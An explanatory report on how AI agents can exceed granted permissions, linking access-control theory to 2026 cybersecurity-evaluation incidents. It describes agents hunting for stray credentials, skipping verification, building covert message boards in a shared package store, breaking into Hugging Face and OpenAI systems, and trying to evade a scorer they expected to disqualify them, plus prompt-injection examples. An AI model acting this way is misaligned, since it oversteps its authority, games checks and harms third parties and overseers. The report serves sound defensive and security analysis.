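# Granted permissions and acquirable capabilities in AI agent deployments

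## Intended scope, granted permissions and what an agent could acquire

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps by calling tools. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an April 2026 post by Claude developer Anthropic, describes a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. While a chatbot can describe how to file an expense claim, an agent can file it. Whoever deploys an agent therefore has to decide in advance what it may do. Those permissions rarely match what the agent could manage to do, and often don't match what the deployer wanted either.

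### How a deployment grants permissions

The model only produces text. To use a tool, which is a function such as "read this file" or "run this command", it writes the tool's name and inputs. The software around the model, called the harness (Anthropic also calls it a scaffold), supplies the instructions and the list of tools, applies approval rules to each request, and then runs the tool or refuses. The result goes back to the model as more text.

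The harness is the first place where permissions are set. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in an automatic mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how that mode works. File reads, text searches and edits inside the project folder run immediately. Most other requests, such as shell commands and web fetches, go to an action classifier, a model that judges a proposed tool call and can block it before it runs.

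The systems that an agent's tools reach, such as a code-hosting service or a cloud account, apply their own access rules independently of the harness. They check a credential, which is a password, key or token that they accept as proof of the right to act. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards institute NIST, points out that many such tokens do not prove who is presenting them, so any program that obtains one can use it. A credential may also grant access unrelated to the task. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), one common type of access token lets an agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access.

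A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to limit what code the agent runs can reach. Sandboxes are safe but tedious to maintain. Anthropic's engineers note that each new ability needs configuring, and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. Sandboxes in daily use therefore tend to have openings that were added because someone needed them.

### Two gaps

Discussions of agent security often conflate three things that need separate names. The *intended scope* is what the people responsible meant the agent to do, whether or not they wrote it down. *Granted permissions* are the actions that the deployment's technical rules let the agent perform directly. *Acquirable capabilities* are actions that nobody granted but that the agent could gain the ability to perform through tools, credentials or other people.

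Permissions can be wider than the intended scope. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) defines P as the set of actions the harness permits, D ⊆ P as the set the instructions assign, and a violation as any action in P∖D that changes the state of something. Kanchi's example is a shared pipeline for testing and releasing software, where the agent's ticket covers one pipeline but its service account can cancel any job in the project. If the agent cancels another team's job, it breaks no technical rule, and the log records an ordinary permitted action. Kanchi attributes the mismatch mainly to organisations granting permissions by role, which changes slowly, while assigning work by tasks that change hourly.

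The gap between intended scope and granted permissions also grows without anyone planning it. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad read-only role because that is quick. When the team then wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, the team grants write access that is wider than intended and moves on. Access to email, files, tickets or code may look low-risk on its own, but the combination lets the agent do things that no one authorized as a whole.

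Kanchi's D is clearly defined because every agent in the study receives a written record of what it owns. Intended scope is usually less clear, and people often discover its limits only after an agent has exceeded them. Anthropic reports a case in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code project, and the agent issued a delete command for branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

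The assumption that D sits inside P can also fail, because the task sometimes needs an action that the permissions do not cover. The agent is then refused but still under instruction to finish, and the second gap, between what it may do and what it could acquire, becomes important. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, makes a similar distinction, using the evaluation incidents of 2026 as examples. In an "authority failure", the agent uses access it already has to go beyond its task, while in a "containment failure" it expands its access by defeating security controls.

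An agent that finds a working password in a file hasn't bypassed any security control, but it can now do something nobody granted. This report counts such access as acquired, because the agent had to take a further step to get it. The boundary between granted and acquired access is blurry in practice, partly because some permissions include many others. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a standing rule that let shell commands run without asking. The rule commonly covered any script in a language such as Python, which Anthropic regards as essentially equivalent to allowing every command. Users who write such a rule probably have only a few familiar scripts in mind.

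### A coding agent that may not deploy

The running example is an invented deployment of a coding agent at a company. The agent may read a repository, run tests in a sandbox, install packages from an internal mirror (the company's own copy of public software libraries) and open pull requests (proposed code changes that a person must merge). It may not deploy to production, the live system that customers use. Its current task is to fix how invoices display dates.

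The first gap already exists, because the agent's permission to open pull requests covers every file in the repository, including the login page, while the ticket covers only dates. The second gap concerns production, which the agent could still affect in at least three ways.

If someone has left a deployment token in a repository's configuration file, an agent with permission to read the repository can read the token, and the production system will accept it. NIST describes keys and tokens left unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs as a frequent problem. Agents may also search for credentials. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and, instead of asking for permission, began systematically searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens.

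The package mirror is a less visible route. The sandbox has to let the agent contact the mirror so that the agent can install packages. If the mirror can contact other company systems, and a flaw lets the agent make it do more than serve packages, the agent has an indirect path to a forbidden system through a permitted one. Nobody could discover this path by reading the agent's list of permissions, because it depends on what the mirror can reach. Shared infrastructure was involved in the 2026 OpenAI evaluation incident, according to Bhushan.

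An agent can also get code into production through a human reviewer, without deploying anything itself. If the agent writes that all tests pass and the change is safe, the reviewer may merge it without checking, and the company's release system ships whatever people merge. The code then reaches production because the reviewer trusted the agent's claim, even though every technical rule worked as designed.

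Human approval, a safeguard many deployments rely on, performed poorly in an Anthropic study. The study had 1,053 paid testers use a coding agent and, partway through, showed them an approval prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own code, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing such prompts with its classifier. The 13.6% rate should not carry over to code review, because merging a pull request is slower than clicking "allow" and, in Anthropic's usage data, people reject 39% of the plans an agent presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests.

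Responsibility for closing these routes is split among whoever manages credentials, whoever runs the network, and whoever sets the standard for code review. A developer who audits only the agent's own permissions will miss them, because those permissions are all in order.

### Least privilege and why agents strain it

The classic answer to excess permission is the principle of least privilege. In its standard form, from Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The idea is a little older. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, a short memo about a time-sharing operating system, credits it to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. The main reason that Saltzer and Schroeder gave was to limit the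 damage from accident or error, which suits agents rather well. (Their paper also uses "capability" for an unforgeable ticket that proves a right of access. Here the word has its everyday meaning of something an agent can do.)

In the 1973 memo, Saltzer already considered what a program could reach beyond its listed permissions. He wanted to make "even potential unnecessary interconnections" impossible, and gave an example from the privileged core of Multics. A program there could ordinarily access only the variables it declared. If those variables included pointers, which hold memory addresses, the program could reach any data in the core. Anyone who wanted to be sure that a particular table was safe then had to inspect every core program that used pointers. A deployment token in a configuration file creates much the same problem, because an agent that reads the file can reach far more than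 its declared access.

People can say beforehand what permissions a conventional program needs. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) argues that this isn't true of agents, because the least privilege an agent needs depends on what the user wants and how the agent goes about it. The invoice ticket might turn out to require a newer date library or access to another team's billing code. If the company grants too little, the agent stalls. If it grants enough for every eventuality, it widens the gap between the intended scope and the granted permissions.

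Researchers disagree about whether granting permissions task by task can fix this. Kanchi thinks it can't, at least at scale, because no organisation reissues its access policies for every ticket. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that it can. According to the paper, companies settled for roles because nobody could reset a human employee's access for each task, but an agent's task arrives as text, from which software can compute a permission set. That seems right to the extent that the text predicts the steps the agent will take. The paper also argues that a credential withheld at the start does not exist in the system, so even a much more capable agent cannot misuse it. This is true of credentials that the provisioning software controls, but not of others, such as a token that an engineer saved in a configuration file and forgot.

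Agents also strain the principle because they treat a refusal as information and try another approach, whereas a conventional script usually stops with an error. This persistence is a large part of why people find agents useful. NIST warns that agents can "unpredictably seek, probe, and execute multiple paths", and that even a strictly limited agent may exploit a vulnerability or find an orphaned credential, one that no one tracks any more. NIST's post draws on public comments and conversations with industry, so the warning is informed opinion rather than a measurement.

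Anthropic's log gives more concrete examples. When a check before deployment failed, an agent ran the command again with an option that skips verification. In a later case, which Anthropic says its classifier stopped, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Agents also overreach when nothing has blocked them. One agent, asked to set up read-only access to billing, reached for a role with full administrative control. Anthropic picked these cases from its own records, so they show that overreach happens but not how often. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test that measured the rate of one narrow form of overreach. Across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than they needed in over 30% of cases.

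### Attackers and agents that overstep on their own

An agent can exceed its intended scope because someone is steering it, usually through prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent will read. Security researchers call a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who has none a "confused deputy". *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1988 paper by Hardy. Six cyber agencies from five countries jointly wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which gives the example of a purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because every entry carries the agent's own identity.

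Similar damage can come about with no attacker at all. In the same guidance, an agent with the goal of maximising a system's uptime disables security updates, since updates cause reboots. Anthropic lists four causes of dangerous actions:

- overeager behaviour, where the agent understands the goal but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve
- honest mistakes, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy
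- prompt injection
- a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own

Only prompt injection requires an attacker, and only the last item requires the model to have a goal its user does not share. Anthropic finds overeager behaviour tricky to catch because the agent's reasoning reads like sensible problem-solving that went a step too far, with nothing hostile in it.

The discussion below focuses on agents that overstep in pursuit of their own task, a problem that overlaps with prompt injection. Kanchi recounts a case from the Cline project, a coding tool, in which an agent that sorted incoming issues shared credentials with the release pipeline. Prompt injection started the compromise, and the shared credentials allowed it to end in an unauthorized release. Narrower permissions would have helped regardless of what caused the compromise, whereas a filter for planted instructions doesn't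 help when an agent oversteps on its own.

Some evidence suggests that unprompted overstepping is common. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested four models on 286 tasks, each with an explicit statement of what the agent was authorized to do. Over 6,864 runs, agents exceeded that authority in 19.2% of delegated tasks, and benign pressures in the situation produced more overstepping than malicious injections did. That comparison depends on which pressures and injections the study included, so it does not show the proportions a company would see in real use. But keeping every attacker out would not have removed the benign pressures that led agents to overstep.

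## What access-control theory says about acquired rights

The coding agent in the running example is not allowed to deploy to production, but it can read a file that holds a deployment token. In the 1970s, when many users and programs shared one machine, computer scientists formalised the question of whether someone who lacks a right could later acquire it, and proved exact results about it. Those results assume that someone has written down every rule by which rights can change, and this assumption is the main obstacle to applying them to agents.

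### The access matrix

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, introduced the usual starting point, the access matrix. It has a row for each subject (a user or a running program) and a column for each object (a file, a device or another program). Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. A simplified matrix for the running example looks like this:

| | Repository | Package mirror | Production |
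|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | read, open pull request | install | |
| Reviewer | read, merge | | |
| Release system | read | | deploy |

The agent's row contains its granted permissions but not its intended scope, because the matrix has no place for the ticket that limits the agent to invoice dates. The matrix also describes only a single moment. Miller, Yee and Shapiro point out in *Capability Myths Demolished* that most people remember the matrix as a static table and forget that Lampson also suggested rules for changing it. Subtle differences in those rules can have large effects on security, so two systems that start with identical matrices may allow very different changes to them.

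### Whether a right can leak

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, made the rules part of the model. In their model, a system has a finite set of rights and a finite list of commands. Each command checks that certain rights are present in certain cells and, if they are, carries out a fixed series of steps. Each step adds or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. One of their example commands lets a subject share a file it owns with another subject. If the first subject's cell for the file contains "own", the command adds "read" to the second subject's cell.

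The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from the current access matrix, could add a particular right to a cell that lacks it. In most systems the answer is trivially yes, because owners can share what they own. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest deleting the "reliable" subjects from the matrix before asking the question. These are subjects who could pass the right on but whom the owner trusts not to.

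"Protection in Operating Systems" proved that no algorithm can correctly determine for every system whether a particular right can leak. The proof shows that an access matrix can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each subject stands for one cell of the tape and owns the subject that stands for the next cell. A right that a subject holds over itself records the symbol in that cell, and another right marks the machine's position and current state. Each command performs one move, creating a new subject when the machine needs more tape. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict that for every machine.

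The proof needs commands that create subjects, because the tape has to grow. Without create commands, the number of possible matrices is finite, so an algorithm can in principle check them all, but Harrison and colleagues showed that deciding safety in general still probably takes exponential time. Safety is also decidable if every command consists of a single step. Such a command cannot both create an object and give someone a right over it, which limits how long the shortest leaking sequence can be. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* later corrected the proof of this result, which had wrongly ignored commands that delete things. Harrison and colleagues themselves called single-step systems "not terribly realistic". Even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two steps.

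Tripunitara and Li also asked whether the original definition captures what people want to know. It counts a right as leaked even if the subject had it at the start, lost it and got it back. For an agent, the natural question is whether a specific subject can gain a specific right over a specific object that it lacked at the start. They proved that this question is also undecidable in general.

It may still be possible to analyze a particular deployment. Harrison and colleagues compare their result with one about the grammars of programming languages. No algorithm can determine for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, but designers can prove that the grammar they use is unambiguous.

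### The take-grant model

Also in 1976, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in which an algorithm can decide safety in time proportional to the system's size, as the textbook chapter *Foundational Results* recounts. Their take-grant model is a graph. Its points are subjects and objects, and an arrow from one point to another carries the rights that the first has over the second. Besides ordinary rights such as read and write, there are two special ones, take and grant. Bishop, in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, states four rules, in each of which x must be a subject:

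- **Take:** if x has the take right over y, and y has rights over z, then x can acquire any of those rights over z.
- **Grant:** if x has the grant right over y, and x has rights over z, then x can give y any of those rights over z.
- **Create:** x can create a new point and hold any rights over it.
- **Remove:** x can give up any of its rights over y.

No rule produces a right over an existing object unless something in the graph already holds that right. A subject can therefore gain the right only if a suitable chain of take and grant arrows connects it to a current holder. Searching the graph for such a chain takes time linear in the size of the graph, even though subjects may create as many new points as they like. The direction of an arrow between two cooperating subjects does not matter. If one agent may take rights from another, the two can also arrange for rights to flow the other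 way.

The deployment token shows the take rule at work:

1. On the company's own diagram, the agent can read the configuration file and the release system can deploy to production. The graph is agent —read→ file, and separately release system —deploy→ production. No arrow leaves the file.
2. The token adds one: file —deploy→ production. Bishop describes a capability, in the technical sense of a ticket, as "permissions encoded as information", and the token fits that description.
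3. The agent's arrow to the file gains a label: agent —read, take→ file. Systems built around such tickets normally keep them out of reach of ordinary programs, so reading a file and taking rights from it are different things. This token is plain text, and an agent that can read it can copy it.
4. The take rule now applies, with the agent as x, the file as y and production as z. It adds agent —deploy→ production.

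Step 4 is mechanical. Steps 2 and 3 are harder because someone has to know that the token exists and recognise that reading it amounts to taking it. Deleting or cancelling the token blocks this route by removing the file's arrow to production. Barring the agent from the file also blocks it, by removing the agent's arrow to the file.

A Purdue doctoral thesis, *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, used an extended version of the model to find weaknesses in an existing system and work out fixes. For an agent deployment, drawing the graph is probably harder than searching it, and the search cannot find a route through a forgotten token that was left out of the graph.

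### Permission and authority

An agent can also affect production without gaining any right over it. In *Paradigm Regained* (2003), Miller and Shapiro use *permission* for what a program may do to the objects it can access directly, and *authority* for all the effects it may cause, including through permitted interactions with other programs. In their example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies, Bob has the authority to read the file but still no permission.

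The copied token gives the coding agent a new permission. The pull-request route gives it authority but no new permission, because the agent's cell for production stays empty throughout. How much authority the agent has depends on both the permissions in place and how the reviewer and the release system behave.

Miller and Shapiro explain that an analyst who doesn't know how the programs involved behave can still reliably conclude that an agent cannot affect production if no chain of permitted interactions connects the two. If a chain exists, the analyst can conclude only that the agent might affect production, because the analysis assumes that every program along the way will act as harmfully as its permissions allow. Knowing how a program actually behaves can rule out some of these effects. For example, a company that knows its release system rejects any change to the login page can rule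 out such changes even though the permissions would allow them.

They also say it is unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege means least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous. Two Unix commands for copying a file show how authority can exceed what a job needs. The command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" gives the copying program two file names, so the program must be able to open any file the user might name. With "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the user's command interpreter opens the two files and passes them to the program, which needs no other access, although on ordinary systems it still runs with all the user's access. An agent that works under a user's account, with written instructions about which files to change, is like "cp" because it can also open files that its instructions don't mention.

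### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates users' code, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed it and the company lost its billing information.

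Hardy finds it hard to blame the compiler's code, because users sometimes have good reasons to send output to another directory, and the system directory did not have its name yet when the programmers wrote the code. The problem arose because the compiler had authority from both the user and its own licence, and nothing specified which authority a given request used.

The compiler had excess authority in two respects. It needed to write only one statistics file but could write to the whole directory. It could also use its own licence to carry out a request that should have relied only on the user's rights. Narrowing the licence to the statistics file would have protected the billing records, but a user could still have overwritten the statistics. Miller, Yee and Shapiro favour systems in which a program cannot name a resource without also presenting the right to use it, as when the command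 interpreter passes "cat" an open file.

Security writing about agents usually treats the agent as the confused deputy, misled by an outsider. In the running example, the package mirror can also be the deputy, if the agent gets it to forward a request to a system that only the mirror can reach.

Each additional agent is another deputy. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, note that limiting each agent does not impose the same limit on the whole task, because two agents that may each make one purchase can make two between them.

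### How papers on language-model agents define escalation

In operating systems, privilege escalation usually means exploiting a bug to gain the access of another user or an administrator. Papers on agents use the term more broadly. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines escalation as any tool call or message to another agent outside T_q, the smallest set of actions required by a user's request q.

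The definition is simple, but it gives some odd results. It counts an unnecessary but harmless file search as an escalation. Yet if an agent can finish its task only by borrowing another team's token, the borrowing belongs to the smallest sufficient set, so the definition, read literally, permits it. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that T_q comes from an imagined oracle and that people often do not know it in advance. They also assume that agents escalate only when hostile input prompts them. This assumption suits a study of attacks, but it leaves out the overeager agents in Anthropic's incident log and the overstepping under benign pressure that *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* measured.

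*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines "semantic privilege escalation" as a series of tool calls that are each authorized but whose combined effect exceeds the intended scope. The coding agent, for example, is allowed to read the configuration file and to write the description of a pull request. If it pastes the file's contents into the description to explain a test failure, everyone who can see the pull request can now see the deployment token. A system that checks each call separately would allow both steps. In the violations Kanchi studied, by contrast, a single permitted action is already outside the assignment.

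How easily a defence can spot a harmful sequence depends partly on which tools it involves. *ToolFence* (2026) describes an agent that a user has asked to summarise a Slack conversation. A planted message tells the agent to find a private document on a cloud drive and send it to an outside address. Those calls use tools a summary does not need, so a defence can block them fairly easily. Misuse within one tool is harder to catch, because a payment tool has the same name whether the agent is making the payment the user wanted or a different one. Blocking every tool missing from the original plan would also be a mistake, since answering an email with a file from the drive may turn out to need a tool the plan left out.

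Wei and Xiong try to address both problems by defining authority in terms of effects instead of tools. An effect specifies an action, a resource and, where relevant, the recipients and the amount. Before work starts, the user grants a set of permitted effects, C. Each call has a "contract", a list of all the effects it could have, and the call may run only if every effect on the list is in C. If the user has only granted sending a summary to Alice, an email to Bob fails the check even though it uses the same mail tool.

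This test alone would not catch a harmful combination of calls. Wei and Xiong treat a plan's effects as the union of its calls' effects, so if every call's effects lie within C, the plan's effects do too. To catch harmful combinations, they rely on data labels and a running record. The labels restrict who may receive the data, and anything the agent derives from the data inherits them. The record tracks what the agent has already used up, such as a spending limit. In the pull-request example, the description would inherit the configuration file's label, and the system would refuse to show it to people who may not see the file, but only if someone had labelled the file correctly.

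Another approach would vary an agent's permissions with how far it can be trusted at a given moment. In *SoK*, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) review more than 200 papers and trace threats as different as planted instructions and tampered tools to the same cause, which is that an agent's permissions stay fixed while its trustworthiness changes as it reads new material.

### Unknown flaws and persuadable people

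Wei and Xiong argue that classical access control fails for agents because it assumes that trusted code fixes a program's requests, whereas an agent composes its own. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) makes a similar point, that a language model in effect represents all possible programs at once. This is a serious difficulty for anyone writing a least-privilege policy, and according to the same paper, existing work has not solved it. It matters less for the safety question. Harrison and colleagues ask what could happen under any sequence of commands, so their analysis already allows for a subject that tries everything. An unpredictable agent is no worse than their worst case, as long as it stays within the listed commands.

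An unknown software flaw amounts to a command missing from the model's list. If the package mirror has such a flaw, a proof that the agent can never reach production would be correct for the model but not for the company's actual systems. Miller and Shapiro likewise count only effects that a program can cause under the system's overt rules. *Agentao* (2026), a harness that enforces policies on agents, assumes that the operating system and its isolation mechanisms work as documented.

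Agents have been able to exploit flaws for some time. Chu cites an early study in which an agent built on GPT-4, now several generations old, exploited 87% of a set of publicly disclosed but unpatched vulnerabilities. In a follow-up, teams of agents exploited undisclosed vulnerabilities. Such flaws also matter in the investigations of the 2026 evaluation incidents.

People fit the models badly for a different reason. Following the advice of Harrison and colleagues, a company might treat the code reviewer as a reliable subject and delete them from the matrix, but the analysis would then miss the pull-request route. If the company keeps the reviewer in and assumes full cooperation with the agent, the answer will always be "maybe". Real reviewers approve some requests and refuse others, depending on what the agent tells them. A graph of rights cannot represent how often people refuse a request,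 which Anthropic measured for approval prompts. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes that a request for confirmation describe the actual external effect, such as which email goes to whom with which attachment, instead of asking whether to continue. This would at least give approvers better information.

Even the known rules are hard to collect in one place, because an agent's request passes through several systems. In Wei and Xiong's example, a policy allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The agent receives a credential for sending mail in general, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid. Each system performs a check, but none enforces the original restriction.

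### Why bounding authority still helps

Defenders can accept these limits and still argue for giving agents as little authority as possible. Miller and Shapiro give the example of the card game Solitaire, which needs to draw in its window, respond to the player and perhaps save a game, but on an ordinary computer can also read the player's email. Removing that access limits the harm from a bug or from malice, without anyone having to predict which will occur. Chu applies the same reasoning to jailbreaks, in which someone talks a model out of its safety training, and argues that the possible harm depends on which tools the agent is authorized to use. *Agentao* has a similarly modest aim, to reduce the authority that passes through the model, make risky actions explicit and keep a record of what happened.

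Wei and Xiong turn the argument into a theorem, which assumes that each call's contract lists every effect the call can have and that every effect passes through a checkpoint that compares it with the grant. A checkpoint lets a call through only if its whole contract lies within the grant, so every effect that occurs must also lie within the grant. This reasoning doesn't depend on the agent's intentions, so it would hold even for a malicious model. Wei and Xiong suggest thinking of the agent as a "talented, corruptible employee".

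Wei and Xiong's guarantee depends on each service's contract being correct. An unknown flaw in a service gives it an effect that the contract omits, and they acknowledge that a wrong contract breaks the guarantee silently. They also assume that no adversary controls the checkpoints' code, and they exclude hidden channels through which a compromised model might leak data. Ji and colleagues tested their enforcement system on benchmarks, but Wei and Xiong have not yet measured theirs in operation.

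Many real systems also appear to fall short of the second assumption. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 live servers that offer tools to agents over the internet. About 41% of them exposed tools with no authentication. The survey also included tests of 119 servers that used OAuth, a common standard for delegating access, and every one had at least one authentication flaw.

The defenders' case is therefore strongest for limits that do not depend on software the agent might subvert. In the systems Miller and Shapiro describe, two groups of objects with no connection between them can never become connected, because every new connection has to come from an existing one. The equivalent for the coding agent would be a package mirror with no network route to production. A flaw in the mirror could still do damage, but it would not give the agent a path to production.

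The forgotten token needs a different measure, and Miller, Yee and Shapiro describe one that would work. Alice wants to give Bob access to Carol but be able to withdraw it later, so she gives him access to a forwarder that passes his messages on to Carol. When she shuts off the forwarder, Bob loses his access, and so does anyone he has shared it with. If deployment tokens worked only through such a forwarder, the company could disable every copy at once, including copies it did not know about. Neither measure would help with the reviewer, who has to be able to merge code for the company to ship any.

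## Investigations of the 2026 evaluation incidents

The hypothetical coding agent could reach production through a stray token, a package mirror or a trusting reviewer. In 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, used or tried all three routes against real organisations.

All of these agents were taking cybersecurity evaluations, in which an agent must break into a target and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. The testers want to measure the most a model can do, so they switch off the classifiers that would block hacking requests from ordinary customers. The agents therefore had permission to attack their assigned targets, but they went out of scope when they attacked people and systems that had no part in the test.

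### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a specific flaw in a specific program. OpenAI has published a technical report on what went wrong. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs how the agents worked together. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

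Each agent ran in a sandbox with no direct internet connection, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. To let them install software, OpenAI gave them access to an internal package store, which ran the commercial product Artifactory. Many agents shared one credential for the store. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions clearly told each agent to use only the specified flaw and said it would fail if it used another approach.

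The agents first used the store to communicate in May, during training runs on other tasks. One agent needed a file it could not get, so it left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, until the store served as a message board. OpenAI found that the agents had used the shared credential and had not exploited any vulnerability.

The messaging is an example of the first gap, because the technical rules allowed it although nobody had intended it. The sandboxes were never isolated from each other, since they all connected to the same store. A diagram of what each sandbox could reach would have shown this.

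By late June agents had also exploited a flaw to gain administrator rights over the store, and in early July it crashed under their traffic. OpenAI withdrew the shared credential from new workloads and replaced the store, which erased the board. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents had built another board. Wijk and colleagues explain that this one needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages, because the product is not designed to stop its users from communicating. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of these agents while the first board existed, and thinks this training probably made the idea of building a board more obvious to them.

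Roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the main board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the attacking agents to an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

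The attack depended on the second gap, between what the agents could do and what they could acquire. From 8 July, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the package store, which had the internet access that the agents lacked. This indirect path was only hypothetical in the running example. Once online, the agents searched for credentials that strangers had exposed. One agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, checked that the accounts had write access, and posted the credentials on the board, where any agent that read them could use them.

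The agents got into Hugging Face's internal systems by combining user accounts with flaws in the platform. The accounts alone would not have let them in. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 production machines that served datasets and took full control of at least one underlying server. They gained administrator-level access to one cluster of machines and created a highly privileged program in another. They also obtained production credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from the first machine to administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. Agents also copied some private data into public repositories, part of it encrypted. One agent opened a draft pull request in a private Hugging Face repository, but the change was never merged.

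The agents also used an exposed credential to stage their files in a third party's account at another storage service. They broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and worked from there, though Modal says its own platform was not compromised. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

Agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems, though these attacks did not contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion. They began on 9 July, when one agent replaced a trusted program image in the package store with an image it controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran the replacement. On 19 July, agents gained full control of the machine underneath the package store and moved on to connected systems. The same day, agents built on a different unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the store, and used it to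 make themselves administrators again. This gave them control of a cloud cluster and tokens for the services that manage OpenAI's secrets, cloud identities and software builds. The agents also created public entry points that may have exposed part of the internal infrastructure to the internet.

The leftover keys make acquired access harder to reason about than what a single agent can reach. The second group of agents could already read the keys, so it did not have to repeat the first group's work. Shutting down the first group would not have removed the access it had acquired.

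OpenAI and the outside investigators differ somewhat on why hundreds of agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online, which would be an ordinary form of cheating. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many of them had been given tasks that were impossible to solve as set. They soon worked out how to produce the right flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they looked for a way around that check. OpenAI was not running any such check, and an agent could have submitted the flag and passed.

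According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents also recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the other agents on the board. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the group. This makes it hard to blame the incident on vague instructions. However, the written limit concerned the method for solving a task, and the agents seem to have treated it as a scoring rule to get around.

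The restriction on direct internet connections was wrongly assumed to keep the agent off the internet. OpenAI concludes that it "proved insufficient when workloads can reach and exploit shared services". The store was connected to both the agent's environment and the internet, so it could have been identified as a possible route before anyone knew of the flaws.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own evaluation records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed nine days later, and a fuller assessment in September added a fourth incident. The four incidents involved four Claude models and seven runs. In every run the agent worked alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with others or to hide evidence.

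The machines were connected to the internet, although the agent's prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic traces this misconfiguration to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests. The prompts also did not specify which systems were in scope or limit where the agent could look for the flag.

Under the definitions used here, the connection was a granted permission because the technical rules allowed the traffic, even though nobody had decided to grant it. The agents did not need to escape from anything, but they had a false description of their own permissions. "You have no internet access" can be a prohibition or a statement of fact. An agent that reads it as a statement of fact may conclude from a website's response that either the test is broken or the website is part of the test.

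The three incidents that Anthropic analyzed in depth went differently from there.

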